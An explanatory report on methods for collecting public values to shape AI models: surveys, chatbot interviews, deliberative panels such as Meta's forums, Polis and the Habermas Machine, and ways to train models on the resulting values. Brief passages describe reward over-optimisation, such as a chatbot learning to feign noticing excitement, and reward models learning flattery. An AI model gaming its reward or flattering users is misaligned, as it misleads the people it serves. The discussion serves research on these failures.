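A survey is the better tool for estimating how common a known view is, and an interview is better for learning which views and reasons exist. The sample sizes are very different. Suppose 2% of people hold a view that no researcher has thought of. With 150 randomly chosen interviewees, the chance that at least one of them holds it is

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95, or 95%.

If 2% of people hold a view and only half of them would mention it, researchers need about 300 interviews to discover it. Estimating that 2% share to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 people, all answering the same question.

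For a decision that will affect millions of users, it makes sense to use both interviews and a survey, starting with the interviews. Geiecke and Jaravel did this to study opinions about new US government policies. They used interviews to learn how, step by step, people thought the policies would work, then tested those explanations with a closed survey. A developer could do the same with values by turning the reasons people give in interviews into survey options, in the participants' own words where possible. The survey should go to a separate sample and include a box for "none of these". If many people tick it, the interviews missed something, and the researchers should interview some of those people next.

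In the homework scenario, a survey written in advance might have asked whether a chatbot should support punishment or encourage curiosity. Dana's interview revealed a preference that this question would have missed: she wanted both room for curiosity and a child who finishes what he starts. A survey would still be needed to estimate how many parents agree with her.

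## Chatbot interviews compared with deliberation among participants

Members of a deliberation panel have to answer people who disagree with them, which participants in a survey or chatbot interview never have to do. Organisers recruit a group that resembles the population, give its members background information, and have them discuss a question before each gives a judgement. This takes participants far more time than an interview, and they can sway one another for reasons that have little to do with good arguments.

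### What members can do for one another

Suppose Dana takes her card about curiosity to a panel on the homework scenario. Luis, a father, tells her that his daughter was curious about everything except her exam subjects, and that at 20 she asked him why he had never made her study. Dana has to explain how a pancake recipe would have helped his daughter, or concede that it wouldn't have. If she replies that Luis just wants obedient children, he can correct her. The closest equivalent in the GPT-4 trial was a transition story, whose characters can't correct a reader who misjudges them.

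Panel members can also question experts. Whether taking away a computer gets a ten-year-old to do his homework is partly a matter of fact, but an interviewer designed to find out what Dana pays attention to has no reason to discuss the evidence. Even a good interview that produces a clearly worded value could leave her false beliefs about children uncorrected.

Klingefjord and colleagues object to briefing participants with material from experts the organisers chose beforehand, because the process then can't recognise expertise that nobody anticipated. A grandmother who has raised six children might know more about homework than the psychologist chosen as an expert, and in a moral graph other participants' votes could move her value up. The objection is fair for panels that treat the briefing as final. But the grandmother can speak on a panel too, and a moral graph has no step that would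 correct a factual mistake most participants share.

Having to defend a view in front of others can lead people to reveal more about their values or to hide them. GPT-4 dismissed the "only with fellow Christians" condition that one woman attached to her "Religious Adherence" card. In a group discussion, a Muslim participant would probably have raised it, and the organisers could have recorded an open disagreement. But she might also have kept quiet about the condition to avoid offending him, and the organisers would then have learned less about her than from a private interview.

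### A weekend on chatbots

Meta held a panel of this kind in October 2023, with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, report that 1,545 people took part in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants in each country deliberated separately, in their own language. In this format, called Deliberative Polling, participants answer the same survey before and after the discussion. They received background material on 38 proposals, with arguments for and against each. They then discussed the proposals in small groups by video, agreed on questions, and put them to a panel of experts who disagreed with one another. Another 1,108 people answered both surveys without deliberating.

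These are some of the changes among the 393 American participants.

| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations even if the user doesn't know | 43.7% | 34.0% |
| Use past conversations if the user knows and can delete them | 67.3% | 78.0% |
| Remind the user in every reply that it is a bot | 33.6% | 19% |
| Draw on the views of the user's national organisations, unless these conflict with human rights or marginalise some groups | 51.4% | 62.4% |
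| Draw on the views of the country that created the chatbot | 44.6% | 57.7% |

Americans became more willing to let a chatbot remember them, provided they could see and delete what it remembered. An agree-or-disagree question without that condition would not have captured this. The last row is harder to explain, because people seem to have become more favorable toward both the user's own institutions and the chatbot's country of origin, which would often conflict for a user in another country.

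Some of the movement probably came from people who had never considered the question before. In Germany, support for making information chatbots predictable rose from 63.2% to 75.0%, while "don't know" answers fell from 14.1% to 2.7% and opposition barely changed. These are net figures, so some people may also have switched sides.

Chang and colleagues also point out that a lack of change in opinion is itself a finding. In Brazil, 84% of participants thought chatbots should be able to use people's online activity with their permission, and 83% still thought so after a weekend of hearing counter-arguments. This result is better evidence of a settled view than 84% in an ordinary poll.

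After the event, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact had risen by 4 to 9 percentage points in every country. They may have learned something true, but the briefing may also have been slanted, because Meta sells AI products and helped to run the event. Everyone in a country got the same briefing, so any slant would have pushed them all in the same direction, much as a single interviewing model can. An advisory committee vetted the material to guard against this. The control group shows whether the weekend changed people's views, but it can't show whether the weekend was fair.

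A panel's results also leave out much of the participants' reasoning. They spent two days giving reasons, yet the main output is a set of percentages, and the Stanford team left most of the analysis of why people changed their minds to later reports. A values card draws on less conversation, but it records one person's reasons.

### From chatbots to agents

Later panels have discussed AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user, instead of chatbots. Meta's next forum made this change in October 2024, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*. In November 2025, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta for a forum of 503 people in the United States and India. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In on the Future* gives the organisers' argument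 for deliberation, which is that the public's understanding lags far behind what companies are building. This is a good reason to brief people first, since an interviewer can hardly draw out someone's experience of a product that person has never used.

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that the participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to the risky tasks if the agent had to protect their privacy or get their approval before finalising anything. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that people in both countries wanted agents to adapt to their culture by asking them about it instead of guessing from their location or language. The GPT-4 trial's scenarios did not cover these topics. However, these answers are rules about products, and learning what people value about having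 the final say would take further questions.

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab used the same method on legislation in October 2025. Its report *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a panel of 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado, who discussed Colorado's law on automated decisions. The lab has also announced a 2026 forum on agents with more companies. According to The Living Library, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have commissioned deliberative projects, as has Meta. This gives the companies considerable influence over what the public deliberates about.

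### What it takes to fill the room

The 2023 forum recruited its 1,545 participants through a survey of 16,344 people, about a third of whom (5,476) were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of those and kept the rest as controls. Only 38.9% of the people they invited took part, so the panel amounted to 9.4% of the original sample. The controls only had to fill in a second survey, and 73.8% of them did, so the weekend itself probably put many people off.

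Chang and colleagues call the participants highly representative and say the results generalise to each country's population. The polling company weighted the answers, but weighting can't correct for differences in people's willingness or ability to spend a weekend discussing chatbots. A bus driver who works Saturdays, for example, was less likely to attend, whatever her age.

Participants' time is the easiest cost to estimate. If the weekend took eight hours per person, 1,545 people spent 12,360 hours on it, which would cost $148,320 at $12 an hour. Fifteen-minute interviews with the same number of people would take about 386 hours and cost about $4,600, plus the cost of running the model. The panel also needs experts, briefing material in every language, and staff to run hundreds of video calls.

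Small workshops cost less in total but reach very few people. Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (*Co-Constructing Alignment*, 2026) held four workshops of about three hours each, with 12 researchers in total, on the use of language models as research assistants. For two weeks beforehand, participants kept a diary of times when a model's response didn't fit the situation. In the workshops they used pictures and mock interface parts as well as words, because people often find it hard to put their values into words. Some suggested dealing with misalignment by not using the model at all. An interviewer that asks what a chatbot should consider in its reply could easily miss that answer, because the question assumes there will be a reply. But the workshops were a weak test of how people handle deep disagreement, because Arzberger and colleagues found participants through academic contacts and grouped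 them by similar discipline.

### Loud voices and visible majorities

In a private interview, Dana doesn't have to share the 15 minutes with other participants. In an hour-long discussion among ten people, each person would get six minutes if they split the time equally. If two confident members talk for half the hour, the other eight have less than four minutes each. The organisers may then mistake those two members' views for the group's, and quieter members may never hear the objection that would have changed their minds.

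Stanford's online platform is designed to prevent this. Its software manages the queue of speakers, encourages people to talk if they haven't volunteered, and steps in if someone is uncivil. It can even out speaking time, but not differences in confidence or status. If Luis is a headteacher, the others may defer to him just as much when he speaks for six minutes as when he speaks for twenty.

Knowing what the majority thinks can change people's judgements even when nobody argues. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave each of 2,159 people two everyday disputes from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. Participants gave a verdict and said how confident they were. Some then saw what share of Reddit users agreed with them, while a control group did an unrelated task. Everyone then answered again.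 People changed their verdict or lost confidence in 15.9% of cases after seeing how opinion had split, compared with 5.3% in the control group.

Seeing the split also made some people more confident. Where confidence could still rise, it rose in 25.9% of the cases where people saw the split, compared with 8.6% of control cases. A panel member who learns that most of the others agree with her could likewise become more certain without hearing any new reasons.

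This can be rational. If 90% of people think I behaved badly, I have some reason to think again, and so does a panel member in the minority. Most judgements in the experiment also stayed the same. But the participants saw anonymous percentages about strangers' quarrels, while members of a panel that meets in person see who disagrees with them and may have to socialise with those people. Chen and colleagues found that people in the minority kept their judgements more often when their own side was at least as certain as the majority. They note that this could protect a minority whether it is right or wrong. The obvious precaution for a panel is to collect private votes before and after the discussion, without showing a running count in between.

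### Voting on each other's statements

Polis is an online tool that allows some contact between participants but no conversation. Participants read short statements by other people and mark each one agree, disagree or pass. They can also add statements for others to vote on. The software groups people by how they vote and looks for statements with support across the groups. Nobody can reply directly to a statement, which prevents shouting matches but also prevents participants from asking what the writer meant.

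Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis for Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 people helped draft a public constitution, according to Tech Policy Press. The resulting principles could be vague, but outsiders can trace a principle to a statement and a vote count without relying on a model's paraphrase. To check a values card, they need the chatbot interview it summarizes, which may contain private details such as an account of someone's abortion.

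Other teams in OpenAI's grant programme tried related designs. In a talk for OpenAI, Teddy Lee described one that measured how much support each part of a policy had in different subgroups, and a Dutch team's platform for AI-supported discussions.

The Habermas Machine (2024) uses a language model to write a group's shared position. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who tied the legitimacy of decisions to a free exchange of reasons. Each member of a small group writes down an opinion. The model drafts a statement meant to express their common ground, the members criticise it, and the model revises it in response. A team that included Google DeepMind researchers found that participants rated the model's statements above summaries written by people. The final statements still represented minority views, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI can help humans find common ground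 in democratic deliberation (Habermas Machine)*.

In this design, several people with different views check the same draft, which is a clear advantage over a values card. If the model had written "feelings of loyalty and blessing" into a group statement, somebody would probably have asked where that came from. But a high rating doesn't show that the group agrees. Luis and Dana might both like "Children need curiosity and structure" and still run their households completely differently. It would help if each member also wrote down one thing the final statement leaves unsettled. Members also communicate only through the model, so if it tended to play down certain objections, every group that used it would be affected.

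### The GPT-4 trial against Polis

Klingefjord and colleagues made the only direct comparison between Moral Graph Elicitation and a method in which participants respond to one another's statements. They ran two Polis exercises, each with 300 people representative of the United States, and compared the results with those from their 500 Moral Graph Elicitation participants.

| | Moral Graph Elicitation | Polis, general | Polis, abortion |
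|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 500 | 300 | 300 |
| Topic | One of three scenarios, which the participant chose | "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!" | The Christian girl considering an abortion |
| Starting material | A conversation with GPT-4 | The first 25 seed statements from Collective Constitutional AI | The first 25 opening answers from the GPT-4 trial |

Afterwards, participants answered questions about legitimacy, such as whether they trusted the process and whether their contributions expressed what they cared about. Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher on every question the researchers considered relevant. This consistent lead is encouraging and fits what people say about AI interviews elsewhere. But with groups of this size, chance alone could produce a gap of about 6 points on a question where three quarters of people agree, so the size of each lead matters.

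The same team designed the winning method, chose the questions and ran all three exercises. Someone who spends 15 minutes telling a courteous chatbot about her life also gets more attention than someone who clicks through a list of statements, and would probably feel better represented even if both methods produced the same guide. A fairer control would give Polis participants an equally long conversation about another subject, or have them spend 15 minutes writing and revising their statements.

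The abortion run was also at a disadvantage because its seed statements were the opening answers from the GPT-4 trial, which the interviews are meant to get past. Polis participants therefore voted on first thoughts, while the other group worked with finished cards. Researchers could seed a new Polis run with the cards instead. If that closed the gap, the interview would explain the original difference, and the moral graph would have added little to how people felt about the process.

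All these ratings are of the process, not of a model trained on its results. The comparison didn't include a discussion panel, so it can't show whether people find an interview more legitimate than a weekend of discussion. Participants from all four countries gave Meta's forum at least 8 out of 10, but they were answering different questions and had spent a very different amount of time.

### Respect for people one has never met

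Participants in the GPT-4 trial had not met each other, but 70.3% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% said they had gained respect for the other participants.

Participants could well learn from reading the cards. Someone who thinks that opponents of abortion simply want to control women may read a card about faith and conscience and discover a motive she can understand. In a live debate, she might have missed it because she was busy preparing her reply. Klingefjord and colleagues argue similarly that the stories give voters some moral reasoning to consider, as a discussion does.

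But the participant has learned only about a card written by GPT-4. Nobody could tell from reading "Religious Adherence" what the woman behind it thought about abortion or other religions. It is easier to respect a stranger when the views you would argue about have been left out. A panel member who comes to respect this woman has heard what she thinks, so that respect is more likely to survive the next conversation.

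Researchers could test whether participants learn about one another by asking them, before and after the process, to predict how people of the other party answer a few questions about the scenario. More accurate predictions afterward would show that they had learned something. To test participants' respect for one another, researchers could have a random half read the opening answers alongside the cards. If the share reporting respect fell from 75% to 40%, that would suggest that much of the respect was a response to GPT-4's editing.

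Signs of mutual understanding in a panel need the same caution. In Meta's forum, AI chatbot users and non-users generally moved towards each other's positions. They might have come to understand each other better, or the smaller group might have tired of disagreeing.

### Three methods side by side

| | Direct survey | Chatbot interview | Deliberation panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Tens of thousands; easiest to make representative | Hundreds to tens of thousands; needs people willing to type or talk | Hundreds to a couple of thousand; needs people with a free weekend |
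| Depth | Positions, and short reasons if the form has text boxes | One person's reasons and experiences | Reasons that have met objections, though the published result may be mostly votes |
| Exposure to disagreement | None, unless the questions include opposing arguments | None in the interview; Moral Graph Elicitation adds other people's cards and model-written stories | Direct, with a chance to reply |
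| Risk of influence | Wording and the list of options | One model's questions, praise and drafting | Briefing, choice of experts, dominant speakers and visible majorities |
| Cost | Minutes per person | About 15 minutes per person, plus the model | Many hours per person, plus experts, organisers and moderation |
| Who can audit the result | Anyone with the questions and anonymous data, who can also repeat it | People with access to the transcripts, which privacy often limits | Anyone can check published briefings and votes; only people with recordings can check the discussion |

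Chatbot interviews and group deliberation carry different enough risks of influence that each can serve as a check on the other. If a value appears in private interviews and still has support after a panel has argued about it, neither a flattering chatbot nor a domineering panel member is a very good explanation for that support.

### Interviews that set a panel's agenda

Organisers usually write a panel's agenda before anyone has spoken, as they did with the 38 proposals in Meta's forum. Interviews could supply the agenda instead. In a near precedent, findings from over a thousand people in a round of Global Dialogues informed the 2025 forum on agents, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*.

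For the homework and abortion scenarios, researchers might interview 500 people and invite 100 of them to a panel. The panel should focus on pairs of values that split the vote and on conditions that participants attached to their cards, rather than on values that nearly everyone accepts. For example, the woman with the "Religious Adherence" card could debate whether a chatbot should encourage every user in their own religion with people who disagree with her. Members should see quotations from the interviews as well as the cards, so that they aren't debating only GPT-4's summaries. A separate survey could then estimate how many people share the panel's positions.

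If the panel took eight hours, the interviews and panel would take 925 hours of participants' time and cost $11,100 at $12 an hour. Sending all 500 people to a panel would take 4,000 hours and cost $48,000. The smaller panel can't estimate public opinion precisely, and the people who accept the invitation will differ from those who don't, so its votes shouldn't override everyone else's.

The chatbot could also interview each member alone after the panel. If Dana told the group that Luis was right about making children study, the chatbot could ask what persuaded her. She might describe his daughter's exams and add a line to her card. Or she might say that she still disagrees with him and only agreed because she wanted to go home.

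## Using the collected values to shape a model

Dana's card makes no difference to the parent with the homework problem until a developer uses it. Klingefjord and colleagues built the graph but only sketched how to shape a model with it. Of the three routes they describe, one changes the model's instructions and the other two change the model itself.

### Looking up a card during the conversation

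The simplest route leaves the model as it is and adds a card to its prompt. The software repeats four steps as the conversation goes on:

1. A language model reads the conversation and describes the moral context in a few words, such as "When motivation is an issue".
2. The software finds the closest match among the contexts in the moral graph and retrieves a winning card for it.
3. The chatbot works out which lines of the card apply to this user.
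4. It writes a reply based on those lines.

Klingefjord and colleagues demonstrate this with a conversation about Ritalin, a stimulant used to treat attention disorders. One of the researchers wrote the user's messages in the role of a fictional parent. The parent tells GPT-4 that their child doesn't want to take his prescription, hates how it makes him feel, and is bored in school. The parent then admits to being overwhelmed, because the teachers get angry when he skips it, and doubts that much else is possible.

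The three messages show why the software has to keep looking for a new card. It might select "Igniting Curiosity" in response to the boy's boredom, and a chatbot following that card could ask what he does when he isn't bored. By the third message the parent is exhausted, and more questions about the boy's hobbies would be unkind.

For comparison, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude 2.1 answer the same messages, choosing the most relevant principle from its constitution for each one. It replied twice that it couldn't give medical advice, suggested talking to the doctor, and ended by telling the parent to stay hopeful. One principle it chose favours the response that most encourages "life, liberty, and personal security", which gives little guidance on what to say about Ritalin.

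The comparison doesn't show how much the cards contributed, because the two conversations used different models with different instructions. A fairer test would give the same model a card in one conversation and a principle in the other. Klingefjord and colleagues also cite the Ritalin conversation as evidence that the values carry over to new situations, but that conversation, about a bored schoolboy, is very close to the trial's homework scenario. Claude's caution also had a purpose, since a parent can't learn from a card about curiosity whether it is safe to stop a medicine.

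Prompting is easy to inspect and undo. The chatbot can show the user which card it is following, and if the developer removes the card, its influence ends with the next lookup. The weak point is the first step, identifying the moral context. Klingefjord and colleagues say language models already do this well, but they give no error rate. The graph also covers only three scenarios, so the closest match to a question about a leaking boiler may have little to do with it. Developers would need a similarity cutoff below which the chatbot uses no card.

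### Training on scores

On the second route, the model writes several answers to a question, and people or another model rate how well each answer follows the winning card. Training then makes highly rated answers more likely, as in RLHF or Constitutional AI. In a long conversation, the developers repeat the lookup and rating for each reply.

The card's list should make rating easier, because checking whether an answer explores what interests the boy is simpler than checking whether it is "good". But the rater still has to interpret the card. If Dana's card lists attention to finishing what one starts, the rater has to decide whether a gentle reminder is enough. When a language model does the rating, it makes that decision about a card that a model also wrote, based on an interview that a model conducted.

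Training can also raise a score without improving what the score was supposed to measure, a problem known as over-optimisation. Under "Igniting Curiosity", the chatbot should look for moments when the user's eyes light up. A text chatbot can't see anyone's eyes, but it could learn to write "I can tell this excites you!" Klingefjord and colleagues argue that a moral graph limits the damage, because each value applies only in its own context and contexts change during a conversation. They concede that over-optimisation could still occur within one context, as in this example.

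### Training on the arrows

The third route uses the graph's arrows as training data. For each context, a model writes one answer for every value that applies. The developers pair the answers, label the one based on the wiser value as better, and train a reward model to predict which answer in each pair is better.

Reward models commonly use this formula, in which *d* is the first answer's score minus the second's:

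probability that the first answer wins = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

If 60% of voters supported an arrow, the matching gap in scores is ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41, and with 90% support it is about 2.20. But if the developers record only the arrow's direction, training treats both as certain wins and widens both gaps as far as it can. The model could become as confident about a nine-to-six vote as about a near-unanimous one. Training on the vote shares would avoid this with almost no extra work.

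A more basic difficulty is that participants voted on whether a character in a story had become wiser, not on which of two replies to a worried parent was better. A model that follows a wise value can still reply clumsily.

This approach also makes the values harder to inspect than they were on the cards, because a reward model only produces a score. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* that reward models can pick up accidental patterns in their training data and biases such as sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. If the answers based on wiser cards are also more flattering, the reward model may learn to reward flattery. Their method, ARGO, converts a reward model into readable scoring criteria, which could help developers check whether the model learned the values on the cards.

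### What came of the fine-tuning project

In 2024, Klingefjord and colleagues were training a model on a new, larger moral graph and expected to find out soon whether users would prefer a model trained this way. They also did not know whether someone like Dana would recognise her value in the model's answers.

In *Wise AI*, a funding appeal for the next step, Klingefjord promised an open-source model, a dataset and an academic paper within four to six months. The appeal raised $5,550, including $5,000 from his co-author Ryan Lowe, and the rest of the budget came from other sources. The final report consists of one sentence about the funding and another referring readers to a newsletter.

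The Meaning Alignment Institute released a model and its training data without an accompanying paper. Its *WiseLLama-8B* (2024) documents the model, which is a fine-tuned version of Meta's small open model Llama 3.1. The team trained it on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers, using a technique that needs no separate reward model.

To train WiseLLama, the team collected and generated questions that were harmful, emotionally heavy or exploratory. A strong language model then identified each user's situation and what it would be wise to pay attention to. The team checked that these considerations were constitutive and then generated answers based on them. The Meaning Alignment Institute had listed the project as a "large-scale synthetic moral graph". The training data did not come from the 500 Americans, so WiseLLama tests the values card format with values supplied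 by a language model.

The model labels parts of its answers with the consideration behind them, and a demo displays the labels as cards. In one example, a sentence about the rush of extreme sports has the label "FEELINGS of being fully alive and present in the moment". The labels help a reader see what the answer is meant to achieve, but a model can learn to write a fitting label even if the consideration had no effect on the sentence. Researchers could test this by changing the label and checking whether the text that follows changes too.

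In its post on the project, the Meaning Alignment Institute describes a test in which 78 crowd workers judged answers to questions the model hadn't seen. It reports that the model lectured users less without being lenient about harmful requests, and that participants found its answers more interesting and novel. The Institute calls the findings "by no means conclusive". If each person had given a single verdict, the margin of error would have been about 11 percentage points.

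A better test would compare three versions of one model: one trained on cards from the public, one trained on cards invented by a language model, and one trained on no cards. About 200 people, each making one blind choice between two versions, would give an 80% chance of detecting a 60–40 preference. If users liked the two card-trained versions equally, the public's contribution would not have made the answers more appealing. Consulting people could still be justified, because they have to live with the result.

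No test of this kind appears to have been published. In *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), the Meaning Alignment Institute announced a broader programme to align companies, markets and democratic institutions as well as AI systems. The announcement reports no new results from a model trained on a moral graph.

### What developers do with the public's answers

When OpenAI created its Collective Alignment team, it planned pilots that would use the grant teams' prototypes to steer its models, according to OODA Loop. By contrast, participants in OpenAI's 2025 survey on the Model Spec each ranked four ready-made answers to each of five to 20 prompts and explained their rankings, with no follow-up questions from an interviewer.

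OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. The team tried two ways of finding changes to the Spec that would close the remaining gaps. In one, a model proposed changes and tested whether they improved agreement. In the other, a researcher read the participants' responses and proposed changes. The researcher inferred that people would want the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a point the automated method had missed.

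OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) mentions updated guidelines on political content. OpenAI acknowledges it did not check the final proposals with participants, so it may have misread what they wanted. It also says it needs to consult people in more depth, with more context and more time for deliberation. An interview could provide some of that context and time.

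More recent work at OpenAI, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), comes close to the second training route. It pairs contested prompts with explicit scoring criteria derived from a crowd. Scores based on them predicted human rankings that the team had not used to develop the criteria, and revealed differences in behaviour between GPT-5 family models. This is encouraging for values cards because it suggests that written criteria can capture much of what people want from an answer. However, training a model to meet such criteria is harder than measuring it against them.

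Training a model on chosen traits also seems feasible. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on a set of beneficial traits improved its models' alignment more broadly. The company chose those traits as a starting point for research and says that deciding which values AI should ultimately have requires "societal deliberation and collective input".

Anthropic has far more interviews but says less about their effect. For interviews completed in December 2025, it tells participants that it will use their responses for research, to improve its models and services, and to publish results. For those since 23 March 2026, it says it may use responses for "research and improvements". Either description could cover anything from training Claude on the answers to giving a product manager a summary, so participants can't tell from either one whether their interviews affected anything.

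Neither company appears to have attributed a specific change in a model or its principles to chatbot interviews. The interviews may have influenced decisions informally, but outsiders can't check this without a record.

Even a named change to a company's principles may take time to reach its models. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead, and training can produce behaviour that conflicts with it. OpenAI has published test scenarios for measuring how closely its models follow the Spec. A developer that adopted Dana's value could likewise publish a few conversations about reluctant pupils and report how each new model handles them.

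### Who decides at each step

A developer that runs the whole process chooses the scenarios, supplies the interviewer, classifies the answers and decides what to adopt. Each step can lose a few objections, and these small losses can add up even if no single step looks like censorship. Suppose 100 participants object to something a chatbot does, and the scenarios give 80 of them a reason to mention it. If the interviewer draws out 80% of those objections, the classifier recognises 80% of the ones drawn out, and the reviewers act on 80% of the ones recognised, about 41 of the original 100 are acted on (100 × 0.8⁴). The losses may also fall mostly on the same objections, such as those that would be expensive to act on.

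The public also has more say over some parts of a model's behaviour than others. OpenAI ranks instructions in a chain of command, with its own fixed rules first, then instructions from businesses that build on its models, then instructions from users. It says it is less likely to adopt the public's proposals the higher in this chain they would apply. People therefore have the most influence over default behaviour, much of which users can already change themselves.

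There are good reasons for some of this. The fixed rules cover matters such as catastrophic risks and breaking the law, and a reader of the Institute's post objected that popular preference is a poor guide for designing a product that could be extremely dangerous. OpenAI also doesn't want its models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, because the company would then be judging moral questions for everyone. The Democratic Fine-Tuning team, however, hoped that public values would give a model enough authority to refuse its users. The GPT-4 trial can't settle this disagreement, because it collected views on what ChatGPT should consider, not on whom it should obey.

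### Safeguards and what they cost in privacy

Publishing the prompts is the easiest safeguard. Klingefjord and colleagues put theirs in a public repository, so anyone can check how the interviewer asks its questions. This doesn't reduce participants' privacy as long as the prompts contain no examples from real interviews. But it makes manipulation easier, since an organised group could rehearse answers that lead to the values card it wants.

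Publishing the transcripts would let outsiders redraft the cards and see what the originals left out. The Meaning Alignment Institute partly did this by releasing a tool for exploring the graph, along with data about participants and their contributions. But full transcripts pose the greatest privacy risk. The published "Religious Adherence" conversation doesn't name the participant, yet a college friend who knew about her pregnancy scare might recognise her. Researchers should ask for consent after the interview, when people know what they have revealed, and let them withhold particular passages. Even then, Dana can't really consent for her son, who is also in her story.

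If people with the most private stories refuse to have their transcripts published, outsiders will see a tamer set than the full one. Outside auditors could read a random sample of all the interviews in a secure setting, but then more strangers would be reading about participants' lives. Auditors also need a record of which conversation led to which card. Deleting that record protects participants but makes it impossible to trace a value to its source, so the developer should schedule the deletion for after the audit and any complaints are over.

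Anthropic's terms let it store the December interviews for up to five years. For the later ones, it may analyse a person's answers across several studies and combine them with aggregated summaries of how people use Claude. This could reveal whether people's stated wishes match what they do, but combining the data also adds information that the person didn't give in the interview. Anthropic also selects any outside researchers or journalists who see the data. An audit would be more credible if somebody else chose who saw it.

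The last safeguard is for the developer to promise, before the interviews begin, that it will respond publicly by a fixed date to each value or objection that reaches a stated level of support. It would say whether it will adopt, defer or reject each one, and why. OpenAI sorted its proposals in a similar way in 2025, but it had made no prior commitment that participants could hold it to.

A public reply to a common value reveals almost nothing about any one person, but a reply to a rare one, such as a card about an unusual illness, could identify the participant. The developer could answer rare cards on a private page that the participant opens with a code, without keeping her name or e-mail address. The woman with the "Religious Adherence" card might have read there why the company had rejected her condition.
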